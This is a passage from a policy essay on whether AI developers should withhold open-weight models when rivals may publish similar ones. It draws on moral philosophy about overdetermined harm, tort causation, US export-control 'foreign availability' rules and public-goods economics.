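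Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang led the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open models, and signatories such as Microsoft and Amazon rent out servers. Meta was trying to regain ground on its rivals, and Zuckerberg used the essay to ask for fewer restrictions on the data American developers can train on.

Anthropic, the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign, sells access to closed models and would gain if governments burdened open ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open source competition" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Amodei answers that a ban would protect American companies from competition but has never been his goal. His testing proposal is less self-serving than a ban because it would cover Anthropic's own models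 and exempt less capable ones from startups and universities. However, large companies could afford the tests more easily than smaller rivals.

OpenAI has an interest on both sides because it sells closed models and also publishes gpt-oss. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two companies as allies on 22 July, but OpenAI signed the letter that weekend.

### Withholding one model and publishing others

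Most developers now publish some models and keep others closed, though much of the case against restraint assumes they do only one or the other. In August Meta published the small Muse Glimmer and kept Muse Spark closed. Meta had trained Glimmer on Muse Spark's outputs, so the public got some of the larger model's abilities without its weights. OpenAI published gpt-oss two days before it launched GPT-5, a closed model.

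Z.ai published GLM-5.3's scores on two hacking benchmarks, tested the model for two weeks with vetted security companies, and then released the weights. Businesses that wanted GLM-5.3 had to wait two weeks, which is a small loss compared with never getting it.

A developer that withholds only its most dangerous model can keep most of its users and influence, and outsiders can still study the models it does publish. It loses the customers who need to run the withheld model on their own machines. The number of those customers depends on how much better the model is than the best open alternative. If the difference is small, the model probably adds little danger either, unless its advantage is in hacking or biology.

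Zuckerberg seems to accept some version of this. In July he said that broad access could address cyber risks, but that governments and other institutions should coordinate on deploying advanced models responsibly when the danger is biological, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*. In August he said that Meta would give its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models, MyJoyOnline reports. If those criteria are serious, some model will eventually fail them, and Meta will have to decide whether to hold it back even if Alibaba is about to publish a similar one.

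## Is a developer responsible for harm that would have happened anyway?

Suppose the futility argument's forecasts are all correct, and Alibaba will publish an equally dangerous model in the week of Meta's planned release, whether or not Meta goes ahead. The argument still needs the moral premise that a developer has no reason to hold back if doing so changes no outcome. Philosophers have argued about that premise for fifty years, mostly with examples about weapons and poison, and still disagree.

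### George and the weapons laboratory

*It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, a 1975 paper by the British philosopher Jonathan Glover, discusses a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that the world would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else will take the job if he refuses. Glover also discusses a similar defence of British arms sales to South Africa. He points out that the excuse covers almost anything, including working as a hired killer or a police torturer, because someone else will always be willing to do it. Hardly anybody accepts the excuse in those cases, yet Glover finds it hard to refute, especially for consequentialists, who judge acts by their consequences.

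Bernard Williams, another British philosopher, described a similar case in *Utilitarianism For and Against*, a 1973 book he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such research, but if he refuses, the post will go to a man without scruples who will pursue the work much harder. Williams says that utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism, tells George to accept, and he thinks this shows a flaw in the theory. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), a set of course notes, describes one of his objections, that the theory makes people responsible for what others do as well as for their own actions.

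Williams wanted a morality that gives some weight to a person's own part in an outcome. Glover calls one version the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist, who said that lies might come into the world but not through him. Glover suspects that people who follow it protect their own moral purity while others suffer for it. If George refuses the weapons job, for example, a keener man takes it and makes worse weapons, which harm strangers.

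This criticism is weaker when applied to a developer. If Meta's restraint has no effect on an attack, it leaves the victims no worse off. Only Meta and the users who wanted its model lose out.

George's situation also differs from Meta's because there is only one job, so if he takes it, the keener man can't. If Meta publishes a dangerous model first, Alibaba can still publish one, and people can then download both. A careful company that says it must publish before a reckless one does would need evidence that its release will keep the reckless one from publishing. DeepSeek's release of R1 didn't keep Baidu from later opening its own models.

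### What else refusing does

Glover remained a consequentialist, so he thought that an act which truly makes no difference isn't wrong. But he thought people are too quick to say that an act makes no difference. The scientist who turns down the weapons job can look for more useful research, which the other applicants might not have done. His refusal may slightly lower the standing of weapons work among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he accepts, years of doing work he despises may damage his character.

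These effects don't always settle the matter. Glover imagines an unknown chemist with a large family and no other prospects, whose refusal nobody would notice, and concedes that he might do better to accept the job. He contrasts the chemist with someone like the philosopher Bertrand Russell, whose example could influence many people. Meta is much more like Russell, since governments and competitors follow its releases closely. Glover wrote that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". But no open-weight developer has yet clearly followed another's restraint, so Meta should not count on that effect.

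Another of Glover's arguments concerns harms too small to notice. A hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. They begin to feel guilty, so the next week each bandit takes one bean from every plate instead. Nobody can notice a single missing bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed no one, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that if a hundred acts like mine cause a noticeable harm, I have caused a hundredth of it. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

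The principle fits the slow rise in hacking ability described earlier, in which five companies each published models only slightly better than the last. None of them could dismiss its own contribution as negligible, and on Glover's accounting each would be responsible for a fifth of the rise. The principle doesn't cover every case, though. Glover treats harms that come in degrees differently from sharp thresholds, such as an election, where extra votes make no difference once a candidate has enough to win. A second model that offers attackers exactly what the first did is more like an extra vote.

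### The two gunmen and the poisoner

Derek Parfit (1984) discusses such problems in the chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" of *Reasons and Persons*. One mistake is to suppose that only an act's own effects can make it right or wrong. His first example is a case of overdetermination, in which two or more causes operate and each would have been enough. X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If that excused them, neither would have done anything wrong.

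Parfit's next case involves pre-emption, in which one cause produces the harm before another can. X tricks a man into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Before it takes effect, Y kills him painlessly. Y's act makes almost no difference to when the man dies, and X's poison never has time to work.

Parfit's answer to both cases is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it causes none by itself. X and Y together harm the man, since he would have lived if both had acted differently. Parfit counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Otherwise Fred Astaire would be implicated too, since the man would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently.

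Parfit's rule has an awkward result for developers. Suppose Meta, Alibaba and Moonshot have all published models that could guide a gang into a hospital's network, and the gang uses Meta's. The smallest group that could have prevented the attack contains all three companies, including Moonshot, whose files the gang never downloaded. The rule also gives little guidance on George's case. If he takes the job, the keener man does no weapons research, so there is no second wrongful act to combine with George's. A developer would be in the same position if its rival had not yet published and was waiting to see whether it would.

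Julia Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, objects to Parfit's rule. She asks why an act that makes no difference to a harm should count as part of the set of acts that caused it. A member of the group could say that the others did the harm and that he merely did something similar. Nefsky thinks Parfit needs to explain why being in the group matters morally.

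Parfit came to doubt the rule too. In the 1988 draft *What We Together Do*, he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to what groups do together. He now thought people should choose the act with the greatest expected goodness, which is the sum of the value of each possible effect multiplied by its probability. Suppose ten miners are trapped by rising water in either shaft A or shaft B, with equal probability. Closing one gate saves all ten if they are in A and none if they are in B. Closing a second gate does the reverse, and closing a third saves nine either way. The right choice is to close the third gate, even though someone who knew where the miners were would never choose it. On this view, a developer should judge a release by what it has reason to believe about its rivals when it decides.

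### A small chance of making all the difference

*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) applies the same idea to buying a chicken. A butcher doesn't notice each sale, but orders another crate of 25 whenever he has sold about 25 birds. Most purchases therefore make no difference to how many chickens farmers raise and kill. But a customer who doesn't know the day's total has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more, so the expected effect of the purchase is one chicken. Kagan assumes that the bird suffers more than the customer enjoys eating it, so the purchase is wrong on consequentialist grounds, although it probably does no harm.

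The calculation works for any number of people. If *n* people share a total benefit *g*, and each has a 1 in *n* chance of triggering a total harm *B*, each person's expected gain is *g*/*n* and expected harm is *B*/*n*. The expected harm exceeds the expected gain whenever *B* is larger than *g*. Parfit had already argued against ignoring small chances when the stakes are high. For example, a nuclear engineer would be wrong to disregard a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people.

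One open-weight release is enough to make an ability public, so Meta's release makes a difference only if every other capable developer holds back. Suppose four other developers have models that could help amateurs make biological weapons, and each independently has probability *q* of publishing its model within the year. The chance that none of them publishes is (1 − *q*)^4. The last column is that chance multiplied by Greenblatt's rough estimate of 100,000 expected deaths a year from open models with such abilities.

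| Chance that each rival publishes | Chance that all four hold back | Expected deaths in a year from Meta's release |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.25% | 6,250 |
| 70% | 0.81% | 810 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 10 |

The last row's support for the futility argument depends heavily on the assumption that the rivals decide independently. Three of the four developers nearest Meta at the open frontier are Chinese. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that Beijing stops all three from publishing, and that any developer it doesn't stop has a 90 percent chance of publishing. The chance that all four hold back is then about 0.5 percent, fifty times higher than if they decided independently, and the expected deaths rise from 10 to about 510. Meta could be more than 99 percent sure that its release would make no difference and still have a strong reason not to publish. At Greenblatt's one to ten million dollars per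 death, the release would need other benefits worth between half a billion and five billion dollars to justify it.

Greenblatt thinks the benefits might be that large, but the calculation doesn't depend on his figure. It shows that if somebody else will probably publish, that is a reason to discount the harm, by an amount that depends on how likely they are to do so.

### When the developer knows

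Kagan concedes that his argument fails for a customer who knows better. He imagines a call from the New Haven Friends of Chicken Consumption, who have proof that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day. One more purchase makes 67, the butcher orders two crates either way, and consequentialism no longer condemns buying the bird. (Kagan sets aside any effect on what other people do.)

The best reply to Kagan on behalf of the futility argument is that developers can look on Hugging Face and see which weights are already public. Rudolf Mösenbacher, in *Können Konsequenzialisten mit Überdeterminiertheit umgehen?* (roughly, "Can consequentialists cope with overdetermination?"), distinguishes thresholds that recur from those that occur only once. Butchers reorder repeatedly, so a customer who doesn't know when the next order is due always has some chance of triggering it, whereas an ability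 becomes public only once. If Kimi K3.1 Pro already does everything dangerous that a new Mistral model can do, and does it as cheaply on the same machines, Mistral's chance of being the one that enables an attack is zero.

Mark Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, rejects expected-value replies of this kind more broadly. One reason to doubt them is that the chance of making a difference needn't be 1 in *n*. A butcher who always orders too much and throws away the surplus may not change his order because of one more sale. Similarly, a gang that already has three adequate models may ignore a fourth.

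Kagan's argument is therefore strong for a developer that would be first, and for one that can only guess what its rivals will do. It gives a follower no reason to hold back a model that adds no danger beyond that of models already released. Most real cases fall in between, because a follower usually knows only that a rival's model has similar scores on general benchmarks, which are a poor guide to danger. To know that its own model adds no danger, the follower would have to compare the two models' dangerous abilities, how easily users can remove their safeguards, and what hardware they need.

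Nefsky and Kagan also disagree about cases in which no single act triggers the harm. In one of Parfit's examples, a thousand torturers each turn up an electric current by an amount too small for the victim to feel. Kagan argues that the victim must feel a difference at some step, because he starts without pain and ends in agony. Nefsky doubts that this argument settles such cases. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), a blog post defending consequentialism, argues that either many of the acts do a little harm each or a few do a lot, and that the expected harm is about the same either way. The dispute matters less for cyberattacks, because a gang either gets into the hospital's systems or doesn't.

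### Three ways to be involved

A developer whose release made no difference might also be blamed for complicity. The philosopher Christopher Kutz, whose view Nefsky discusses, thinks people share responsibility for a collective act when they intend to play their part in it. In his example, two friends have a picnic, and one ruins a bed of flowers by spreading the blanket on it while the other fetches the drinks. The second friend did nothing wrong, but still owes the gardener some response, perhaps an apology or help with the cost, because the picnic was his as well.

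A developer doesn't intend to take part in a ransomware gang's project, so it isn't complicit in Kutz's sense. It is more like one of the many drivers who together damage the climate, who Kutz accepts have no joint project. A looser definition of complicity includes anyone who knowingly helps, which could cover the company whose model the gang used. Even if publishing the model was reasonable, the company might owe the hospital help afterwards, such as engineers to repair its systems. Nefsky doubts that this kind of link to a harm shows the original act was wrong.

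People who appeal to rights start with the victim. In Parfit's poisoning case, Y violates the man's right to life even though the man is about to die. A gang that destroys a hospital's records can't defend itself by saying that another gang would have done it next week. The developer, however, is a step removed from the harm, and most of the millions of people it publishes for are harmless. On a rights-based view, the question would be whether it exposed others to a serious risk without adequate reason. If it did, pointing out that its rivals were doing the same is a poor defence.

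Suppose Meta and Alibaba have published equally dangerous models, and a gang attacks a hospital. The three views judge Meta as follows:

| What the gang did | Consequences | Rights | Complicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used Meta's model, with Alibaba's as a spare | Depends on the harm Meta should have expected | Wrong if Meta took an unreasonable risk | Meta helped, and may owe the hospital something |
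| Ran both models, either of which was enough | Same | Same | Both companies helped |
| Used Alibaba's model and never opened Meta's | Same | Same risk, but Meta's model harmed nobody | Meta did not help with this attack |

The first two columns barely change from row to row because Meta knew the same things in every case when it published. Luck determined which file the gang opened. Complicity depends on what happens after publication, so it helps more in deciding what a company owes a victim than in deciding whether to publish.

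On all of these views, Meta would be wrong to publish a model it has good reason to believe is the first to let amateurs cause mass deaths, unless the benefits are enormous, and there is no objection to publishing a model that doesn't help attackers. The views differ on a dangerous model that exactly duplicates one already available. A strict consequentialist sees no harm in publishing it, while someone who cares about complicity may object to helping a murderer even when he has other helpers. *Overdetermination and Obligation*, a book chapter on such cases, places the wrong in the intentions of the people who act. By that standard, a developer would act wrongly if it wanted attackers to use its model, which few developers do.

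Fairness gives a developer a further reason for restraint only if others are holding back. If Amazon and Moonshot withhold dangerous models at some cost, and Meta releases its own and takes their customers, Meta profits from their restraint. Glover thought that someone who stops helping to push a car is unfair to the others because they have to push harder, whereas someone who doesn't vote doesn't make voting harder for anyone else. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) notes that people who care about fairness might call both unfair. Nefsky answers that a duty to do one's share makes sense only if one's share could help bring about the result.

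### Selling arms to South Africa

In the early 1970s, British governments and companies could say that France would sell South Africa whatever Britain refused to sell. Meta made a similar point about the Chinese military chatbot built on Llama.

Arms dealers usually know their customers. When Britain sold helicopters to South Africa, it knew that it was arming a government that enforced apartheid, so the complicity argument was strong even if other countries were willing to sell. When Meta publishes weights, it doesn't know who will download them, and nearly everyone who does will have a lawful purpose. That makes Meta more like a shop that sells kitchen knives, and its position is easier to defend, at least until it has reason to think that the model is much more useful to murderers than a knife is.

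In other ways the arms dealer has a better excuse than the open-weight developer. Like George's post, an arms order is filled only once. If Britain sold South Africa the twenty helicopters it wanted, France lost the order and South Africa still had twenty. Attackers can use more than one model, so another release adds to their choices. Even a model that only equals existing ones makes the ability harder to withdraw, because if Alibaba's model disappeared from the main download sites, attackers would still have Meta's. A helicopter seller also keeps some influence after the sale because the buyer needs spare parts, whereas Meta has none over copies on other people's computers.

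Glover's remarks about influence also apply to governments. A country that has stopped selling arms can press others to stop without looking hypocritical. In November 1977 the United Nations Security Council made an arms embargo against South Africa mandatory. Covert suppliers remained, but it was no longer safe to assume that someone else would sell every kind of weapon. That assumption had rested on what other sellers were doing at the time, and they could change their minds.

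### Two fires

To decide whether a defendant caused an injury, a court normally asks whether it would have happened without the defendant's act. That test gives an absurd answer when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, since both people who started them could escape liability. In a 1920 case about a fire from a railway engine, Minnesota's highest court held that the railway could be liable if its fire was a material or substantial factor in the damage. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many American courts follow, now treats each of two acts as a cause of the harm if either alone would have been enough to produce it.

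The rule is different if one fire burns the house down before the other arrives. The person who started the first fire can't avoid liability by showing that the second would have destroyed the house, and the person who started the second isn't liable for destroying it. Similarly, if a gang used Meta's weights in an attack, Meta would gain little on this point by proving that Alibaba's would have worked as well, and Alibaba would not have caused the attack. Courts may still reduce the damages if the victim was about to suffer the same loss.

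Besides causation, the hospital would have to show that Meta owed it a duty of care and acted carelessly, and Meta would argue that the gang's deliberate crime broke the link between the release and the harm. The hospital might not know which model the gang had used. In a 1948 California case, two hunters had carelessly fired toward a third, and nobody could tell whose pellet had hit him in the eye. The court held each hunter responsible unless he could prove that the pellet wasn't his, which it could do because both had been careless and both were being sued. A hospital would find it much harder to sue every developer whose weights a gang might have downloaded.

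## How has export control treated goods that foreigners already sell?

American export law has contained a version of the futility argument since the 1970s. If an American company needs a licence to sell a machine tool to China, and a Swiss company already sells an equally good one there, the American company can argue that the licence requirement loses it the sale and achieves nothing. The legal term for this is foreign availability, and the law sets out what the company has to prove and what happens if it succeeds.

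### From joint control to the 1979 act

The Export Control Act of 1949 let the president restrict almost any export, and the government used it against nearly all trade with communist countries. According to a history by International Business-Government Counsellors, officials soon saw that controls would fail if other countries sold the same goods freely. Talks with allies led to the Coordinating Committee, or CoCom, through which Western governments agreed on what to keep from the Soviet bloc. A 1951 law threatened to cut off American aid to countries that didn't cooperate.

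Joint control never covered every supplier, so Congress also had to decide how to treat goods that buyers could get from other countries. A 1977 law limited national security controls on goods that were freely available abroad in significant quantities and comparable quality. The president could keep such a control if dropping it would harm national security, but then had to start negotiations to end the foreign supply. The Export Administration Act of 1979 kept this approach. In the U.S. Code (2014), foreign availability was "a fundamental concern" that the government should eliminate by negotiation whenever possible. When the government restricted exports for foreign policy reasons, such as showing disapproval of a country's conduct, it also had to consider whether that country could buy the goods elsewhere.

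### The four tests

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, sets out the procedure in Part 768 of its regulations, BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*. It applies only to goods controlled for national security. A claim has to pass all four tests:

- **Available in fact.** The country makes the item itself or can get it from a third country. Sales receipts, contracts and eyewitness reports of the item in use all count as evidence.
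- **Non-US source.** The supplier is outside American jurisdiction.
- **Sufficient quantity.** There is enough of the item to make the American control ineffective. For a rival such as China, that means enough to meet its military needs, so that American sales would add little.
- **Comparable quality.** The foreign item is alike in function, technology, performance and service life, and in anything else relevant to the reason for the control.

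A company that has been refused a licence has 90 days to claim foreign availability, and the Commerce Secretary then has four months to rule. If the claim succeeds, the Secretary approves the licence or removes the control, unless there is a foreign-policy reason to refuse. Anyone can ask at any time for a control to be removed, and the Secretary can also open an inquiry. Removing a control also frees less sophisticated items of the same kind.

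The president can override the finding for six months, but the government must use that time to negotiate with the countries that supply the substitute. If the talks are progressing, the president can extend the override by up to a year. If they fail, BIS has to drop the control. The United States can therefore maintain the control alone for up to 18 months while it tries to persuade others to join. That is a long time in AI, roughly the interval between DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

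Part 768 also keeps small exceptions from adding up. A company that wins its claim over a refused licence gets approval only for the quantities and countries in its application. BIS may not grant a series of such approvals that together allow enough exports to make the control pointless. Most safety frameworks that compare each new model with the last public one lack a rule like this.

Few companies seem to use the procedure. In its *Submission for OMB Review*, a notice about the procedure's paperwork, BIS expected two respondents, each spending 255 hours on a submission. The regulations also look neglected. In May 2026 they still listed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all NATO members since 2004, among the controlled countries.

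In 2018 the Export Control Reform Act repealed most of the 1979 act, including the section on which Part 768 rests. The new act's policy statement, in the U.S. Code, is milder. Under it, unilateral controls on items "widely available from foreign sources generally are less effective", and the government should use them only to protect specific national security and foreign policy interests. This is close to the weaker futility argument, that restraint achieves little rather than nothing. Officials are left to judge whether that limited effect is enough to justify a control.

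### Computers, encryption, satellites and chip-making machines

In July 1989 the Commerce Secretary, Robert Mosbacher, ended licence requirements for desktop computers of the same class as IBM's AT, which was then five years old. His department had found that manufacturers outside CoCom were already selling equivalent machines to the Soviet bloc. The Defense Secretary, Dick Cheney, objected. This is close to a pure case of foreign availability, because the substitutes were real and nobody could realistically negotiate with all their makers.

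The government resisted loosening its controls on encryption for longer. For much of the 1990s it ordinarily let companies export encryption software only if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. In 1995 a French student broke a Netscape message encrypted with a key of that length in eight days. Foreign programmers were meanwhile writing strong encryption. Eric Young in Australia, for example, helped write the free library that became OpenSSL. A foreign availability claim would have had a good chance, but when President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to Commerce Department control in November 1996, the new rules exempted it from mandatory foreign availability reviews.

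The United States also sought joint controls. In December 1998 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's looser successor, agreed to restrict mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits, but they dropped the limit two years later. In January 2000 the American government let companies sell strong encryption to most foreign customers after a technical review. It did so partly because foreign substitutes existed, but also because American software companies had lobbied hard and a lawsuit had challenged the controls as a restriction on speech. The old controls also left defenders with lasting weaknesses. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force many websites and browsers to fall back on the weak export-grade keys, which developers had never fully removed.

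Commercial satellites are a less clear case. In 1999 Congress put them back under the stricter munitions rules, after accusations that two American manufacturers had helped China improve its rockets while investigating failed launches. The European company Thales Alenia Space then sold satellites that it marketed as free of restricted American parts, and China launched several of them. American officials later concluded that some of the parts were restricted, and the company dropped the product. By the end of 2014 the government had moved most commercial satellites back to the lighter Commerce rules but kept its ban on exporting them to China.

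The satellite control achieved its narrow aim of keeping American satellites off Chinese rockets. But it also applied to sales to friendly countries, where European manufacturers offered good substitutes and American companies lost business. The government eventually dropped that part of the control and kept the part aimed at China.

Joint control has worked better for the machines that make advanced chips. The United States restricted their export to China in October 2022, but Dutch and Japanese companies made some of the most important ones. The Dutch and Japanese governments did not introduce their own controls until months later, in 2023, and Chinese chipmakers bought heavily in the meantime. Joint control was still feasible because only a handful of companies could make the machines, and they were based in the United States or allied countries.

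The number of suppliers seems to explain much of the difference between these cases. Dozens of manufacturers could build a desktop computer, and anyone with enough skill could write encryption software. Open-weight AI is somewhere in between, with about five developers near the frontier. But three of them are in China, which can't be expected to join an American control as the Netherlands did.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

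The Biden administration applied something like foreign availability to AI models in January 2025. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created the first export control on model weights, covering closed models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, BIS believed that no existing model met the conditions but expected some to do so soon.

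BIS's rule exempted published weights, and the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) promised that it "does not in any way inhibit" their publication. The exemption followed partly from older export regulations, which don't cover published software and technology at all, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. BIS also cited a July 2024 report by the NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that had advised against restricting open weights.

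Oddly, the exemption would have let an American company post the weights of a model above the threshold on Hugging Face without a licence, for anyone to download, including customers in China. The company would have needed a licence to send the same weights directly to a single customer there, and BIS would normally have refused it.

WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that closed models were also exempt if they were less powerful than the strongest published one. This is the foreign availability argument with a limit that rises as stronger models are published. A spy has little reason to steal a closed model if a stronger one is free to download. If the strongest published model had taken 2 × 10^26 operations to train, a closed model at 3 × 10^26 would need a licence. If Moonshot then published a model trained with 4 × 10^26, the closed model would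 stop needing one that day.

BIS's standard for models was looser than Part 768 because it compared them only by the number of operations used to train them. That number is easy to count but a poor guide to danger. A developer that filtered everything about pathogens out of its training data would use nearly as many operations as one that didn't. Publishing a model trained for general conversation could therefore have lifted controls on a closed model that was far better at hacking. Part 768 would have required an official to compare the abilities that led to the control.

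The rule also treated foreign and American models alike. If Meta had published the strongest open model, it could have ended the control on a weaker closed model from Anthropic. The 1979 act was meant to deal with suppliers that the United States couldn't command, but under this rule an American company's release would have counted as the substitute.

Nobody found out how this would have worked, because BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it was rescinding the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says the requirements would have stifled American innovation. BIS did not formally repeal the rule until 16 November 2026, when it released a new rule stating that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US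 AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) confirms that the November rule took effect on 19 November. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts serving such customers. The government can at least try to track chips, and China has fewer good substitutes for Nvidia's products than the rest of the world has for American models.

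Officials can still control particular models without a general rule. According to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*, the June 2026 order that shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was an unpublished letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use them. A second letter two weeks later exempted "certain trusted partners". Part 768 requires BIS to publish its findings on foreign availability in the Federal Register, but nothing about the order appeared there, so there was no public assessment of whether foreign models could have replaced the two.

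### Kimi K3 and the four tests

Suppose an American developer has a closed model that can write working attacks on modern browsers, and the government requires a licence to export its weights. The developer claims that Moonshot's Kimi K3 makes the requirement pointless. Kimi K3 is a better example than its successor, K3.1 Pro, because the British and American institutes have published results on Kimi K3's hacking ability.

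Kimi K3 is clearly available in fact, since anyone can download it, and its source is foreign, because Moonshot is a Chinese company. BIS asks claimants how far the foreign item relies on American technology, and ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* reports that the White House has accused Moonshot of distillation. If the accusation is true, American work helped to create the substitute, much as American parts ended up in the European satellites. The substitute would still be just as available, but the government could use the distillation as a reason to act against Moonshot, and the Treasury has threatened sanctions.

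Published weights easily meet the quantity test, because one file can supply the whole world. The test matters more for machine tools, since a foreign factory that makes ten a year may be no substitute for an American one that makes a thousand. The hardware to run a model of Kimi K3's size may still be scarce, and a government or large company can find it more easily than a small criminal group can.

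The claim fails on comparable quality because Kimi K3 never got its own code to run in a browser in the government tests, while the best American models often did. Kimi K3's high general scores would not change this, since the regulations require officials to look at the attributes that led to the control, which here would be the ability to attack browsers.

The claim would probably succeed for a weaker American model that could only do what Kimi K3 does, such as occasionally taking over a small, undefended office network. The government would then have to remove the control, or override the finding and negotiate with Beijing, which was drafting its own export ban on hacking tools.

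Almost any leading Chinese open-weight model easily passes the first three tests, so the result depends almost entirely on the fourth. People who call restraint futile usually offer evidence for the first three, that the models exist, are foreign and are free to download.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The legal tests concern goods that already exist. BIS accepts a foreign company's written statement that it would sell an item it produces, so Moonshot's promise on 16 July to publish Kimi K3's weights might have counted eleven days before their release. The futility argument often relies on guesses that would not count, such as that Alibaba will train something similar next spring. A developer that adopted the legal standard could cite only rivals' finished models that were available or about to be.

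A finding of foreign availability also only permits a company to sell. When Mosbacher lifted controls on the desktop computers, no manufacturer had to sell one to Moscow. Congress decided that the state shouldn't forbid a sale that makes no difference, partly because a prohibition takes away someone's freedom and income. That doesn't settle whether the company ought to make the sale, and a developer that withholds its own weights isn't forbidding anyone else to do anything.

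A government can also do more about a foreign substitute than a company acting alone, and it usually knows more about whether one exists. A president who keeps a control in spite of foreign substitutes can negotiate with the supplying country, offer it something in return, or threaten it, as Congress threatened US allies in 1951. Meta can't negotiate with Beijing in that way. BIS can ask intelligence agencies for evidence on every claim that a substitute exists, but Meta can't ask them what Alibaba is about to release.

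Export controls also address a different kind of harm. They mostly aim to keep goods from a foreign state, so Part 768 measures quantity by the needs of that state's armed forces. Kimi K3's release is good evidence that the Chinese army would gain little from a similar Meta model. It is weaker evidence that a gang with two desktop computers would gain little, because those computers could run Muse Spark Open but not Kimi K3. The gang might also be in the United States, where export controls don't apply.

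Finally, BIS can recommend restoring the control if it learns that foreign availability has ended or never existed. Computers already exported will stay abroad, but they will age and need spare parts, and BIS can stop later shipments. Published weights don't age or need parts, and their users don't depend on further shipments that BIS could stop.

With weights, the foreign supply is equally hard to reverse. A Swiss manufacturer's machine tools stop being available if it goes bankrupt, but copies of Kimi K3 would survive Moonshot's bankruptcy or an order from Beijing to stop publishing. A developer that publishes because Kimi K3 is available therefore need not worry much that it will disappear. The main risk is that the developer misjudged how the two models compare. BIS could correct such a mistake for later exports, but the developer could not undo its release.

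## What kind of collective problem do open-weight releases create?

American controls on chip-making machines needed Dutch and Japanese help, because one willing supplier would have been enough to defeat them. Open-weight developers are in a similar position, since one developer's release could undo the restraint of the others. Economists who study such problems start by asking how separate people's efforts combine.

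### Dykes, missiles and published weights

Contributions to a public good, such as flood protection, can combine in different ways, as Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot*. Economists had traditionally assumed that the total supply is the sum of what everybody contributes. If ten villagers fill sandbags for one wall, an eleventh villager's bags add as much as anyone else's. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets everyone's protection. On a low-lying island where each family builds the dyke along its own stretch of coast, the sea comes in over the lowest dyke. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. If several batteries fire at one incoming missile, the city needs only one of them to hit.

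Published weights follow the best-shot rule for ability. An attacker can download any of them, so if *c*ᵢ is the score of developer *i*'s best published model on some dangerous task, the ability available to the public is

*F* = max(*c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ)

Protection therefore follows the weakest-link rule. If five developers have published models that score 30, 35, 40, 45 and 60 on a hacking test, the best public model scores 60. The best score would still be 60 if the model scoring 45 had not been published, but it would be 45 without the model scoring 60. Commey's model of delay has the same structure, because an attacker waits only as long as the quickest of several routes to a substitute takes.

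A family can raise a neglected dyke the next summer, but open models spread irreversibly, as Casper and colleagues stress. The maximum therefore covers every model ever published. If the developer at 60 becomes more careful, the public still has its model at 60, and any release threshold that compares new models with published ones stays at 60 too.

The weakest-link rule gives people a strong reason to contribute when others do, although it also seems to support the futility argument, since there is little point in building a high dyke beside a low one. A family that skips its dyke floods the whole island, including its own house, whereas a villager who skips the sandbags can rely on everybody else's. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this by having people make their choices in sequence. As the theory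 predicts, people relied on others' contributions least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule.

An island family that neglects its dyke only saves some work, but a developer that publishes when its rivals won't can win all the customers who want a strong open model. Even without that temptation, people can settle for too little protection, because no family gains by building a higher dyke if it expects the others to build knee-high ones. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, studied weakest-link problems in which people know only their own costs. They found several equilibria, meaning outcomes in which nobody gains by changing course alone, and even the best one was inefficient.

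The weakest-link rule fits an attacker who needs only one good model, but it doesn't fit every danger. If the danger is that a model escapes its user's control, each model people run has its own chance of escaping, so a second one can add to the risk even if it is no more capable than the first. Holding back a comparable model then removes one source of accidents, unless the people who would have used it run more copies of the rival's model instead.

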